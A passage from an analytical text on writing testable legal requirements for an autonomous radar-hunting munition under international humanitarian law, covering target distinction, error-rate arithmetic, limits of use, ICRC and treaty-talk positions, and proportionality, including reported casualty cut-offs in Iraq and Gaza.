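For laws vaguer than a speed limit, it is not enough to give engineers the text, or even to add a lawyer to the team. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool. In the successful mixed team, the law student learned how the program was built and wrote the instructions in a form close to code, and the two partners kept checking each other's understanding. A weapons programme could do the same, with the lawyers writing test cases as well as definitions. It could also have two teams encode the same duty separately and treat every mismatch as a question for the lawyers. This costs little compared with field trials,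 and it exposes ambiguous words before the munition is used. With a word such as "excessive", on which experienced military lawyers themselves disagree, the mismatches may never go away, and the army needs some other way to handle the word.

### Five ways to handle an open term

Suppose the lawyers have noticed that "military objective" leaves open whether radars that serve both civilian and military aviation count. One response is to set a cautious threshold. The recogniser gives each vehicle a score for how closely it resembles an air-defence radar, and the army could raise the score needed for a strike from 0.90 to 0.99. This might cut the civilian vehicles selected from five in 1,000 to one in 1,000, but make the munition ignore a third of the real radars. The army may then send more munitions or use a cruder weapon. Someone must also decide whom the caution should protect. The treaty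 settles this when there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, but a bankruptcy tool that is cautious about creditors' money is harsh to debtors. A threshold also helps only with doubts that lower the score. The museum's truck might score 0.995 and still be selected, because it really is a radar truck.

The army could instead restrict the munition to clear cases, for instance by banning its use within 50 km of any airport. The ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to targets of stable legal status uses the same reasoning. A tester can easily check such a limit, and it excludes the places where radars that nobody can classify are likely to be. But it also makes the weapon less useful, and an enemy who learns of the limit can put its radars beside airports, which would endanger civilians more. Somebody still has to decide which cases are clear, and Fuller's truck shows that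 a case can look clear until a person who knows the place explains what the object is doing there.

Passing doubtful cases to a person keeps the judgement with somebody whom the law addresses. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue more generally that a government that automates one part of law enforcement, whether surveillance, analysis or action, should preserve human intervention elsewhere. They reason that legislators wrote many laws assuming officials would sometimes be lenient, so perfect enforcement would change the law without a vote. On this view, a city that uses cameras to detect drivers who run red lights might have an official read each case before it issues a ticket.

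Referring cases to people takes staff time. A benefits office that makes 100,000 decisions a year and refers 5% of them has 5,000 files to read. At half an hour each, that is 2,500 hours, or more than one official's working year. If the office is understaffed, officials end up spending two minutes on each file, and the referral becomes a formality. The munition's operator needs a working radio link and information that the sensors don't provide, such as the flight schedule of the local airport. An operator who has only the recogniser's blurred image adds little. More staff won't help if the system fails to flag a doubtful case. It can flag a low score, but nothing would lead it to flag the museum's truck.

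Another approach, which Heydari and Leowald propose for legal AI, is to test the procedure instead of the outcome. Where the law is determinate, as in calculating a deadline, their system would prove that the answer follows from the formalised rule. Where the law is open to interpretation, the system would guarantee only that the argument covers every required step and that each step follows from the one before. An army could have its own assessments checked in this way, for example by confirming that the file on a dual-use radar records what the radar contributes to enemy operations, what civilian traffic depends on it, who would be in danger if it stopped working, and which alternatives the staff considered.

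Such a check catches omissions, which are common when people work under pressure, but it can't catch a bad premise. A staff officer who writes "no civilian flights expected" without looking at a schedule will produce a complete and logically valid file. People also learn what the check requires. If it requires a paragraph on alternatives, every file will have one, and after a while those paragraphs will probably all be the same. Reviewers can limit these problems by checking a sample of premises against other evidence, which requires someone with access to the intelligence.

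Finally, the engineers can ask lawmakers for a rule. The negotiators who banned most cluster munitions wrote features such as a minimum weight for each submunition into the convention, and a parliament could define "undue hardship" by income and family size. This is the only one of the five options in which the people with authority over the law change it. It is slow, and a treaty requires agreement among states with different weapons and enemies. Like all rules, the new one will give the wrong result in some borderline cases, and it will leave others undecided. If a treaty protected "radars used for civil aviation", somebody would still have to decide whether that included a radar that handles one civilian flight a week.

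Armies and public bodies will usually combine several of these methods, and knowing why a word is unclear helps in choosing them. A threshold suits a vague word, because there is a scale on which to set it. Referral suits a word that legislators left open on purpose, provided the case goes to the person they intended to decide it. For cases nobody foresaw, limits on where and when the system operates are the most reliable protection, because they work even when the system detects nothing unusual.

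### Who may settle the meaning

Every method except the last lets someone other than the legislature decide, at least provisionally, what the law requires. That may be a programmer, a company, a ministry or a standards committee. A court can later reject that interpretation, but by then the system may have applied it in thousands of decisions.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk civilian systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. High-risk systems include those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. If the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.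 A company can comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its system meets those requirements.

The Commission originally asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the obligations for high-risk systems, in some cases until as late as August 2028, so that companies wouldn't have to comply before the standards and other supporting tools were ready. A provider without a standard to follow has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means.

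Cofone (2026) objects in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards by which others measure their systems. Parts of the Act give this objection some force even where a standard exists. The provider declares its system's accuracy, and the measures it used, in the instructions for use. For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including decisions on benefits, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. A provider could follow every step and still choose a measure that makes its system look good, such as overall accuracy on a caseload where 95% of applicants qualify. A program that approved everybody would score 95% on that measure.

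A standard for wrongful refusals of benefits requires deciding how to measure them and how many to tolerate. The usual objection to regulators writing the standards is that they lack the technical knowledge, and this applies to the first decision. An official who has never trained a model may demand a measurement that is impossible or, worse, one that is easy to satisfy and worthless. The people who build the systems often know most about how to measure wrongful refusals, but they have no special authority to decide how many are tolerable, because that depends on what a society owes to people who need support. A regulator could let companies propose the measurement, pay independent experts to look for flaws in it, and set the threshold itself. The Act leaves room for something like this, because the Commission may issue its own common specifications if the standards are missing or inadequate.

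None of this applies to the munition, because the AI Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If an army lends its image-recognition software to the police for a civilian purpose, the Act covers that use. Weapons have no equivalent of the harmonised standard, so each state has to set its own, and the ministry that wants the weapon usually decides how accurate it has to be. The ministry may know the technology better than a civilian regulator would, but its conflict of interest is at least as serious as a company's, and it can keep its accuracy threshold secret.

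An army can reduce this problem without a new treaty by recording each legal interpretation separately from the requirement that depends on it. For the dual-use radar, the entry would give the words of Article 52, the interpretation the army adopted, the others it considered, the name of the legal adviser who approved the choice, and the events that would reopen it, such as the munition's first deployment near a civilian airport. Engineers should not sign the entry. A tester who finds a radar that fits none of the interpretations can stop the trial and send the case back to that adviser instead of choosing an expected answer on the spot.

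## Requirements for telling military targets from civilians

A strike on the museum's radar truck could be unlawful even though the recogniser identified the truck correctly. For many other objects, and for people, correct identification is an even weaker guide to legal status.

### Status that a sensor can't detect

Recognising an object largely settles whether it is a military objective if the object is military by nature, like a tank. Recognition helps much less with objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. One of the ICRC's examples is a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, which looks the same before and after the enemy decides to cross it. A civilian bus that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does so. A recogniser that labels it "bus" is correct both during that time and when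 attacking the bus would be a crime.

An engineer can partly address this problem by giving each judgement about status an expiry time. An intelligence officer confirms that an object is a military objective and states how long the confirmation holds, and the weapon must not strike the object after that. The confirmation might hold for a week for a military radar but only ten minutes for the bus, which would rule out a munition that searches for 30 minutes.

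The status of people is harder to determine because it can depend on why someone acts, which a camera does not record. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them remains protected, but one who is taking them to the other side is participating directly in hostilities and is a lawful target while doing so.

A soldier who is a lawful target can also become protected within seconds. Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is defenceless because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. But no treaty lists the gestures that count as surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. Sensor readings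 of a soldier laying down a rifle may resemble those of a soldier about to raise one. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently, or crawl towards the enemy to get medical care.

### The rule on doubt as a requirement to abstain

The Protocol's two presumptions of civilian status differ in scope. Article 50(1) covers any doubt about whether a person is a civilian. Article 52(3) covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, and only doubt about whether they are contributing to military action. If a vehicle under a tarpaulin might be either a radar or a delivery truck, the doubt is about what the object is, so Article 52(3) doesn't clearly apply, but the duty to verify targets still does. In the ICRC's broad view, an attacker in any such doubt must assess whether there are enough indicators to justify an attack, and the presumption makes that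 assessment especially demanding for normally civilian objects.

States don't agree on how much doubt triggers the rule. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that Article 50(1) applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the article doesn't override the commander's duty to protect their troops. Two armies could therefore have legal reasons to set different doubt thresholds for the same munition.

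The usual way to turn the rule into a requirement is to make the system abstain when its confidence is below a set threshold: "The munition shall not begin a dive unless it estimates a probability of at least 0.99 that the vehicle is a listed radar." The requirement should also cover missing and conflicting evidence. If the shape matches but the vehicle emits nothing, or if one of the two sensors has failed, the munition should keep searching.

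This requirement covers less than the legal rule does. The 0.99 measures only doubt about what the vehicle is, so it wouldn't prevent a strike on the museum's truck.

A tester must also check whether the recogniser's estimates are calibrated, meaning that they can be read as probabilities. Of the vehicles it scores at about 0.99, roughly 99 in 100 should be radars. But a recogniser that is calibrated on the test range can be badly wrong in the field, because the mix of vehicles there is different.

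### Why half the alarms can be wrong

Imagine that munitions of this type examine 10,000 vehicles over a campaign. Of these, 100 are air-defence radars and 9,900 are civilian. The recogniser is right 99% of the time on each class. Engineers set out the results in a table called a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged as a radar | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radars | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
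| Total | 198 | 9,802 | 10,000 |

The recogniser raises 198 alarms, and half of them are wrong. It misclassifies only 1% of civilian vehicles, but they outnumber radars 99 to 1. As with the benefits program that approves everybody, overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because a recogniser that never flagged anything would also score 99%.

The share of alarms that are correct is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of vehicles that are radars, *h* is the proportion of radars that the recogniser flags (the hit rate), and *f* is the proportion of civilian vehicles that it flags (the false-alarm rate). If *p* is 0.01, *h* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01, only half of the alarms are correct. Among 10,000 vehicles, 100 would be radars, and the recogniser would flag 99 of them. For 99% of alarms to be correct, it could flag only one of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. That is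 a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundredth of the recogniser's actual rate. Showing that a system has reached such a low rate takes a great many trials.

The earlier requirement that this munition select no more than five of 1,000 civilian vehicles now looks weaker. At that rate, it would select about 50 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, so a third of its selections would still be wrong.

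The same arithmetic undermines the threshold of 0.99. Test sets often contain about as many targets as non-targets, because the developers want to study radars. On such a set, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the vehicle is a radar. In the campaign, the odds before looking are 1 to 99. The two cancel out, so a vehicle that scores 0.99 in the field is as likely to be civilian as not. To be 99% sure, the munition would need a score of about 0.9999. A requirement that states a confidence level should therefore also state the mix of vehicles it assumes.

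The result is worse if the intelligence is wrong and the marked square contains no radars, because every alarm is then false. If the munition examines 200 civilian vehicles in its half hour and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance that it flags at least one as a target is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they rarely are, but it shows why a weapon that keeps searching until it finds a match needs a low false-alarm rate even more than a high hit rate.

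### Why the law contains no such number

The law applies to each attack, not to an error rate across many attacks. The Protocol does not allow an army to hit civilian vehicles at some fixed rate, such as one in every hundred strikes. It also does not make every mistaken strike unlawful, because a commander can do everything feasible to verify the target and still be wrong. What is feasible depends on the information and time available, which vary between attacks.

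A universal figure would also be hard to choose. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce very few wrong strikes on an empty test range but many on a motorway. If a treaty instead fixed the share of alarms that must be correct, somebody would have to estimate the number of civilian vehicles before each attack, and the figure would be only as reliable as that estimate. Under either figure, hitting an empty delivery truck and hitting a full school bus would count as the same error, although the harm is very different and is a matter for proportionality.

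An army that buys the munition must still choose an acceptable error rate, record it as its own policy, and be able to explain why a lower rate wasn't achievable.

### Human performance as the benchmark

One popular answer is to require the machine to distinguish military targets from civilians at least as well as a person does. The Protocol was written with human attackers in mind, and human attackers make mistakes. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while the ship's combat system was recording a climb. If a machine would make fewer such errors, insisting that a human recognise the target would lead to more civilian deaths. The United States made a related argument at the 2019 Geneva talks, where, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE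 on LAWS*, it acknowledged that emerging technologies could strengthen the implementation of IHL.

The benchmark is also practical, because testers can show a crew and a recogniser the same vehicles and count the mistakes each makes. Nobody knows what error rate the law would accept in the abstract.

Comparing people with the machine raises two problems beyond the University of Queensland's objection about the varied conditions of war. The result depends on which people take part, since a trained analyst with an hour will beat a tired conscript with ten seconds. It also depends on what the test allows them to do. A crew that sees only the munition's images can't wait for the vehicle to move, ask another unit about it or check whether a nearby airport runs its own radars. A test that removes these options will make the machine look better than it would in a real operation.

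Average error rates also don't measure how the errors are distributed. Different crews make different mistakes and can learn from each other's, but 500 munitions running the same software will all make the same mistake about the same kind of truck until somebody changes the software.

There is also a legal objection to using an average soldier as the benchmark. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse an army from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a remotely piloted drone could have carried out the attack with fewer errors, the army can't justify using the autonomous munition by showing that it makes fewer errors than an average soldier. On this argument, the munition should be compared with the best method the army could feasibly have used in that attack.

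Human performance works best as a minimum standard. A recogniser that does worse than a competent crew with realistic information should fail, because the army already has something better. A recogniser that matches the crew has passed a useful test of recognition, but the army still has to show that nothing feasible would do better and that somebody has determined the status of what the munition will hit.

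### Limits of use

Restricting where the munition is used can also protect civilians, without any improvement to the recogniser. With the same 100 radars and the same 1% false-alarm rate, but 100 civilian vehicles in the area instead of 9,900, it raises 99 correct alarms and one false one. Getting the same result among 9,900 civilian vehicles would require cutting the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold.

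Governments discussed such limits in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The version of December 2025 proposes that states limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. For the example munition, an engineer could write the four limits like this:

| Limit | Constraint | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
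| Target type | The munition accepts only target profiles from a signed list of three radar models | Testers try to load a profile for a tank, an unsigned profile and an altered one |
| Area | The munition doesn't begin a dive if the predicted point of impact is outside the marked square | Testers fly it along the edge in strong wind and feed it false satellite positions |
| Duration | The munition disarms itself no later than 30 minutes after launch | Testers cut the power for a moment in flight and see whether the clock restarts |
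| Number of engagements | A single authorisation permits at most three strikes, however many munitions are in the air | Testers launch twelve munitions against ten dummy radars and jam the links between them |

The last constraint, on the number of strikes, matters only for a group, because each munition can strike only once. If twelve munitions have to exchange signals to keep count of their strikes, jamming will break the count. A safer design arms three of them before launch and uses the other nine only to search. All four limits must also stay unchanged in flight. The GGE on LAWS draft would have states ensure that a system can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, and testers can check this by comparing the stored values before and after a flight.

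Each limit reduces a different part of the risk. Cutting the search from 30 minutes to ten would reduce the number of vehicles examined from 200 to about 67. In a square without radars, the chance of a wrong strike would then fall from 87% to about 50%. Reducing the search area has the same effect if the munition then meets fewer vehicles. The limit on engagements caps the number of civilian vehicles hit at three, however poor the recogniser is, but it doesn't make any single strike more accurate.

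The limit on target type restricts what the munition searches for, not what it hits, so it doesn't protect a civilian truck that resembles one of the three models. The law also requires an attack to be directed at a "specific military objective". Bruun and colleagues report a dispute about whether, for weapons that work from target profiles, this can be a class of targets or must be one particular target. If it must be one particular target, an order to strike any listed radar in the square would be unlawful however well the munition performed.

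The ICRC would add a fifth limit, that armies use these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The munition can't check this itself because the reliability of its recogniser is in doubt. The requirement therefore has to apply to the unit, which might have to watch the square for two hours before launch and record every vehicle that enters. An hour-old count is a much weaker basis for an attack near a road that refugees are using than on a closed military range.

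### The ICRC's proposed restrictions on targets

Two of the ICRC's proposals would rule out the targets whose status is hardest to determine. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives treaty wording for both. The first would restrict autonomous weapons "to military objectives by nature". The second would ban systems designed or used so as to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any other systems whose target profile represents people.

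Objects that are military by nature have a stable legal status and a more distinctive appearance. According to the ICRC, a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one. Limiting a system to these targets therefore brings recognising a target closer to establishing that it is lawful, although the commander must still judge the military advantage.

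The ICRC supports the ban on targeting people mainly because it is difficult to judge whether someone has surrendered, is wounded or is directly participating in hostilities. It says a swarm of weapons unable to recognise a surrendering or unconscious soldier may leave no survivors, and so break the ban on conducting hostilities on that basis. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons, although human rights law permits police to use force only as a last resort. The treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines legal is a precedent for banning only the weapons that target people.

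A tester could check part of the ban on the example munition. Its list of profiles should contain no people, and heated dummies moving through the square should never trigger a dive. A less obvious failure is that the recogniser may have learned from its training images to treat a group of soldiers as evidence of a radar, just as it may have learned to detect sand. Testers can photograph the same vehicle with and without people around it and see whether the score changes.

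The GGE on LAWS has moved away from the ICRC's wording on targets, "military objectives by nature". Its December 2025 draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", a vaguer phrase. By the following summer, the draft no longer included the restriction, and the ICRC complained about its removal.

States that oppose extra restrictions mostly object to new obligations in general. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued in 2025 that the experts should detail the core requirements of existing IHL and specific measures that help to implement them. It objected to "human control" as a new term that states interpret in different ways. Russia contends that existing IHL already governs these weapons, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, and has argued that the talks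 must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In March 2026, Pakistan replied to such objections that states should judge a safeguard by whether it meets the challenges of this century, not by whether its words already appear in IHL (Varella, 2026, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

The opponents are right that the ICRC's proposals go beyond existing law. A lorry full of ammunition can be a lawful target because of its use, but the restriction would bar autonomous weapons from attacking it, and an enemy might respond by moving more supplies in ordinary lorries. The attacker could still strike the lorry with a weapon that a person aims. The ICRC accepts that some of the attacks it wants to rule out might be lawful today, but replies that earlier treaties also restricted weapons that the general rules didn't ban, to balance military usefulness against the risk to people.

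The November 2026 conference of the treaty's member states didn't settle the argument. Russia reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which then disappeared from the mandate for further talks (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). But a state can adopt either restriction without a treaty. Even if it considers existing law sufficient, it still has to decide what goes on its munition's list of targets, and it can leave out people and ordinary lorries as a matter of national policy.

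### Deception and look-alikes

All the figures so far apply only if the vehicles in the field resemble those in the test, and an enemy has every reason to make them differ. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of hacking, false signals and other countermeasures.

A radar crew can hide by switching off its transmitter, covering the antenna or parking in a barn. If this cuts the hit rate to 50%, the munitions in the campaign will flag about 50 radars instead of 99. They will still flag 99 civilian vehicles, so about two in three alarms will be wrong. A commander who notices the missed radars may then lower the threshold for a strike, which would lead the munitions to flag even more civilian vehicles.

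The enemy can also build decoys. Article 37 of the Protocol permits them, as well as camouflage. Serbian forces put out dummy tanks in 1999, and NATO aircraft bombed some of them. Attacking an inflatable radar fitted with a cheap transmitter wastes a munition but usually harms nobody. The danger is greater if the transmitter is on a truck that civilians are using. The attacker still has duties to those civilians, because under Article 51 one side's violations don't release the other from its obligations.

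Some civilian vehicles unintentionally resemble the target. Television crews use trucks with large dishes on the roof, and journalists in a war zone are civilians. The campaign's 99 false alarms might be scattered at random among the 9,900 civilian vehicles, or they might all be broadcast trucks. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, but in the second the munition attacks every television crew it encounters. It would still get a perfect score on civilian vehicles if the test set had no broadcast trucks.

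The requirement can replace the single average with a separate error limit for each type of civilian vehicle most likely to cause confusion, including broadcast trucks, weather radars and mobile cranes. The army can also give an independent team a fixed budget and two weeks to fool the recogniser with materials that an enemy could buy, then share the results with the commanders who will use the recogniser. Neither measure will find every weakness, because the enemy has longer than two weeks and learns from each attack.

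New information can also change whether a launch is lawful. According to the ICRC, activating an autonomous weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. An army that learns its munition attacks broadcast trucks therefore can't rely on earlier test results to launch it near a press centre. Its requirements should name the person who receives such reports and can withdraw a target profile. They should also set a deadline for withdrawing it, perhaps 24 hours, and prohibit launches in the affected areas in the meantime.

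## Requirements for proportionality and precautions

Suppose the munition's recogniser correctly identifies an air-defence radar parked beside a bus station. The radar is a lawful target, but the strike may still be illegal because of the civilians nearby. The army can estimate how many people the strike will probably kill or injure and what it will damage. But it has to judge how much military advantage destroying the radar would bring, and whether the harm would be excessive by comparison.

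Counting the dead can show that an estimate was wrong, but not that six deaths were too many. The army can also estimate part of the military advantage, such as how many hours its aircraft could cross the area safely once the radar is gone, but somebody still has to decide how many lives those hours are worth. Somebody also has to choose the numbers that computational models of proportionality assign to the harm and the military advantage.

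### Estimating the harm

Armed forces call the first task collateral damage estimation. A 2009 instruction from the US Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out a five-level method. Staff start by confirming the target and checking whether anything civilian lies within reach of the weapon's effects. If so, they refine the assessment in steps, accounting for the weapon, fuse, direction of attack and construction of nearby buildings. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level, if the earlier levels haven't removed the concern.

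In simplified form, the casualty estimate for a building is *A* × *d* × *c*, where *A* is the floor area the blast reaches, *d* is the number of people per square metre at that hour, and *c* is the share of them the blast will probably kill or injure. If the blast reaches 400 m² of the bus station and *c* is 0.25, the daytime estimate, with five people per 100 m², is 400 × 0.05 × 0.25, or five casualties. At night, with 0.4 people per 100 m², the estimate is 0.4 casualties.

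A tester can check each of these inputs. Weapons trials give the blast area and, less reliably, the casualty share. The number of people is usually the least reliable input, because it changes by the hour and intelligence staff often have to infer it. The 2009 instruction states that its method leaves out weapon malfunctions and passers-by whose presence nobody can predict.

Reports from Gaza show how an estimate can go wrong. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that the Israeli military often estimated the number of civilians in a building from mobile phone use across the wider neighbourhood. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, had described a similar calculation that April, in which the software counted five people in a house that normally held ten if half the neighbourhood's residents had left. The average may be correct for the neighbourhood, but a house where a family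 stayed and took in relatives might hold 15. A requirement on the estimate should therefore limit the error for each building, and testers should check the estimate on buildings where someone has counted the occupants.

### What a casualty cut-off decides

In many armies, a local commander needs approval from someone more senior for any strike estimated as likely to kill more than a set number of civilians. During the invasion of Iraq, US air commanders needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, if a strike was likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved all of them. The cut-off evidently determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was legal.

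A cut-off makes a good process requirement because testers can enter a strike with an estimate of 31 and confirm that the software rejects a local commander's approval. This test shows only that the decision reaches the right person.

Suppose the cut-off is ten civilian deaths, and two strikes would each probably kill eight civilians. One would destroy a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city. The other would destroy an empty supply truck that the enemy can replace by evening. The local commander may decide on both strikes, because the cut-off does not depend on military advantage. But the law may well permit the strike on the launcher and forbid the one on the truck. A third strike that would kill 12 people might also be lawful if it stopped a larger missile attack. The software should therefore describe a strike below the cut-off as "within your authority" and never as "proportionate",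 and it should require the commander to record the military advantage whenever the software estimates any civilian harm.

The best-known recent cut-offs for civilian deaths are those journalists have attributed to Israeli forces in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used Lavender, an AI tool that marked people as suspected militants. According to two of them, in the early weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative that Lavender marked. For some senior commanders, it authorised more than 100. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike, and that limits in earlier conflicts had usually been much lower.

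The Israeli army told The Guardian, which published the officers' testimony alongside +972, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people it could attack. It said its procedures require it to assess the advantage and expected harm for each target individually, and that it doesn't carry out strikes when the harm would be excessive. It later acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its forces had followed the law.

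Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can set a limit of 20 and still require officers to weigh each strike below it. The legal question is whether they did. If one figure really covered every junior operative, it is hard to see how officers could have weighed each strike, because the advantage of killing a junior fighter depends on what that fighter is doing. Approval logs would provide some evidence. If officers approved nearly every strike with an estimate of 19, whatever the target, they were probably applying the cut-off without weighing the strike. If far more estimates came out at 19 than at 21, staff may have been lowering them to avoid asking for permission.

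### Two risks with the same average

An estimate also has to express uncertainty. Suppose one strike will certainly kill two civilians, and another has a 95% chance of killing nobody and a 5% chance of killing 40. The average is two deaths in both cases, because 0.05 × 40 = 2.

Article 51 refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" but doesn't specify how to treat such a pair. If "expected" means the average, the two strikes have equal expected harm. If it means the most likely outcome, the second strike has no expected harm, which seems too generous to the attacker. If it covers any outcome that a careful commander would take seriously, the military advantage of the second strike has to justify 40 deaths, or at least many more than two. With a cut-off of ten deaths, a local commander can approve both strikes if staff apply it to the average, but only the first if they apply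 it to the worst outcome a careful commander would take seriously.

The munition produces risks like the second strike whenever it is active, because nobody knows at launch where it will find a radar. If 5% of the square surrounds a market, and a strike there would kill 40 people, the average number of deaths does not reveal that risk. The army should therefore require the estimate to list the possible outcomes with their probabilities. The army can then forbid dives near the market, which removes the 5% risk, so nobody has to decide how to weigh it.

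Experience is a poor check on such estimates. A unit that carries out 20 strikes like the second one has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of killing nobody, and may conclude that its staff are too cautious. The source of the 5% also matters. If the 5% is the chance that families are sheltering in a basement, and a drone could check in ten minutes, the duty to take feasible precautions probably requires the commander to send the drone.

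### How much experts disagree

Even with a perfect estimate, someone has to decide what is excessive. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), an experiment published in the European Journal of International Law, the philosopher Daniel Statman and four colleagues tested whether experts agree on this. The participants were 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

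In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), participants read about a country defending itself against an unjust invasion. It could attack the enemy's military headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value, or a fairly small air base, which would have tactical value. Both were near densely populated areas, the opportunity would probably be gone the next day, and no less harmful method was available. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or up to a number of deaths that they had to name. They could also decline to answer.

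The academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, which suggests that they understood the principle. For those who named a number, the table gives the maximum number of deaths they accepted.

| Target | Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters | Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 |
| Headquarters | Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 |
| Headquarters | Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 |
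| Air base | Academics | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Air base | Officers | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Air base | Public | 40 | 12 to 100 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would allow at most 50 deaths and another quarter would allow at least 500. A system that permitted 100 deaths would exceed the limit set by at least half the officers, but at least a quarter of the officers would permit 200. The ranges leave out the most extreme answers, so the full disagreement is larger.

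Neither the academics' disciplines nor the officers' combat experience explained the spread. Nationality mattered more, with Americans accepting more deaths than the others and disagreeing more among themselves. Under the researchers' modest standard of agreement, the middle half of a group's answers could span a range no wider than the median. Neither academics nor officers met this standard for either target, even after the researchers separated Americans from the rest. The non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median for the headquarters, while the American officers' range for the same target was 5.43 times the median.

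These numbers may overstate the disagreement among staff in a real headquarters. Only 66 academics and 99 officers named a figure for the enemy headquarters. The descriptions were also vague about the military advantage, so two people could apply the same standard and still differ because they imagined different effects on the war. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who responded to the study, lists this as one cause, along with conflicting moral intuitions and the vagueness of the rule itself. Staff with better information might agree more, but probably not closely enough to give a tester one correct number, since officers whose armies teach the same rule differed consistently by country.

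### What a proportionality test can score

If experts disagree this much, most cases have no single correct answer to test against. Marking a system against the panel's median of 50 would count a limit of 200 as an error, although many of the officers accept it. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article about the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance.

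Statman and colleagues, who did the original research, are less pessimistic about extreme cases. They argue that experts can reliably recognise clearly excessive harm, and suggest that the treaty's drafters may have had only such cases in mind when they chose the word "excessive". An army could use these cases to test software. For example, it could ask 20 military lawyers about a strike that would kill 200 people to destroy one parked truck, and include the case only if at least 19 gave the same answer. The test would also need clearly lawful strikes, because otherwise software that rejected every strike would get a perfect score.

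The lawyers shouldn't learn how a strike turned out before they answer. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, note that IHL requires investigators to consider only the information available when the commander decided. A lawyer who knows that a school bus drove past as the strike landed may find that hard to ignore.

Between the extremes, testers can check whether the system is consistent. If it accepts 20 deaths for an attack on a headquarters, it should accept 10 for the same attack. If it accepts 20 for a target of low value, it should not reject 20 for a more valuable one under the same conditions. Its answers shouldn't depend on the order of the cases or on an irrelevant number in the file. The experiment included similar checks, and academics, though not officers, gave different answers depending on which target they read about first.

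A system that passes all these tests avoids obvious violations and doesn't contradict itself. It could still be far too permissive in the middle range, where the researchers say most strikes fall. Amichai Cohen, a specialist in international law at the Israel Democracy Institute, therefore wants to shift attention from the number to the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. In his response to the study, he notes that in the few cases where international criminal courts convicted people for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also failed to take every precaution, and that he knows of no conviction for excessive harm alone.

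### Why precautions are easier to test

Proportionality requires comparing deaths with military advantage, which have no common unit, but many precautions require only comparing one expected death toll with another. For example, if a night strike on the radar beside the bus station would do the same military damage as a day strike, with 0.4 expected casualties instead of five, planners can tell that the night strike is better without knowing the radar's military value.

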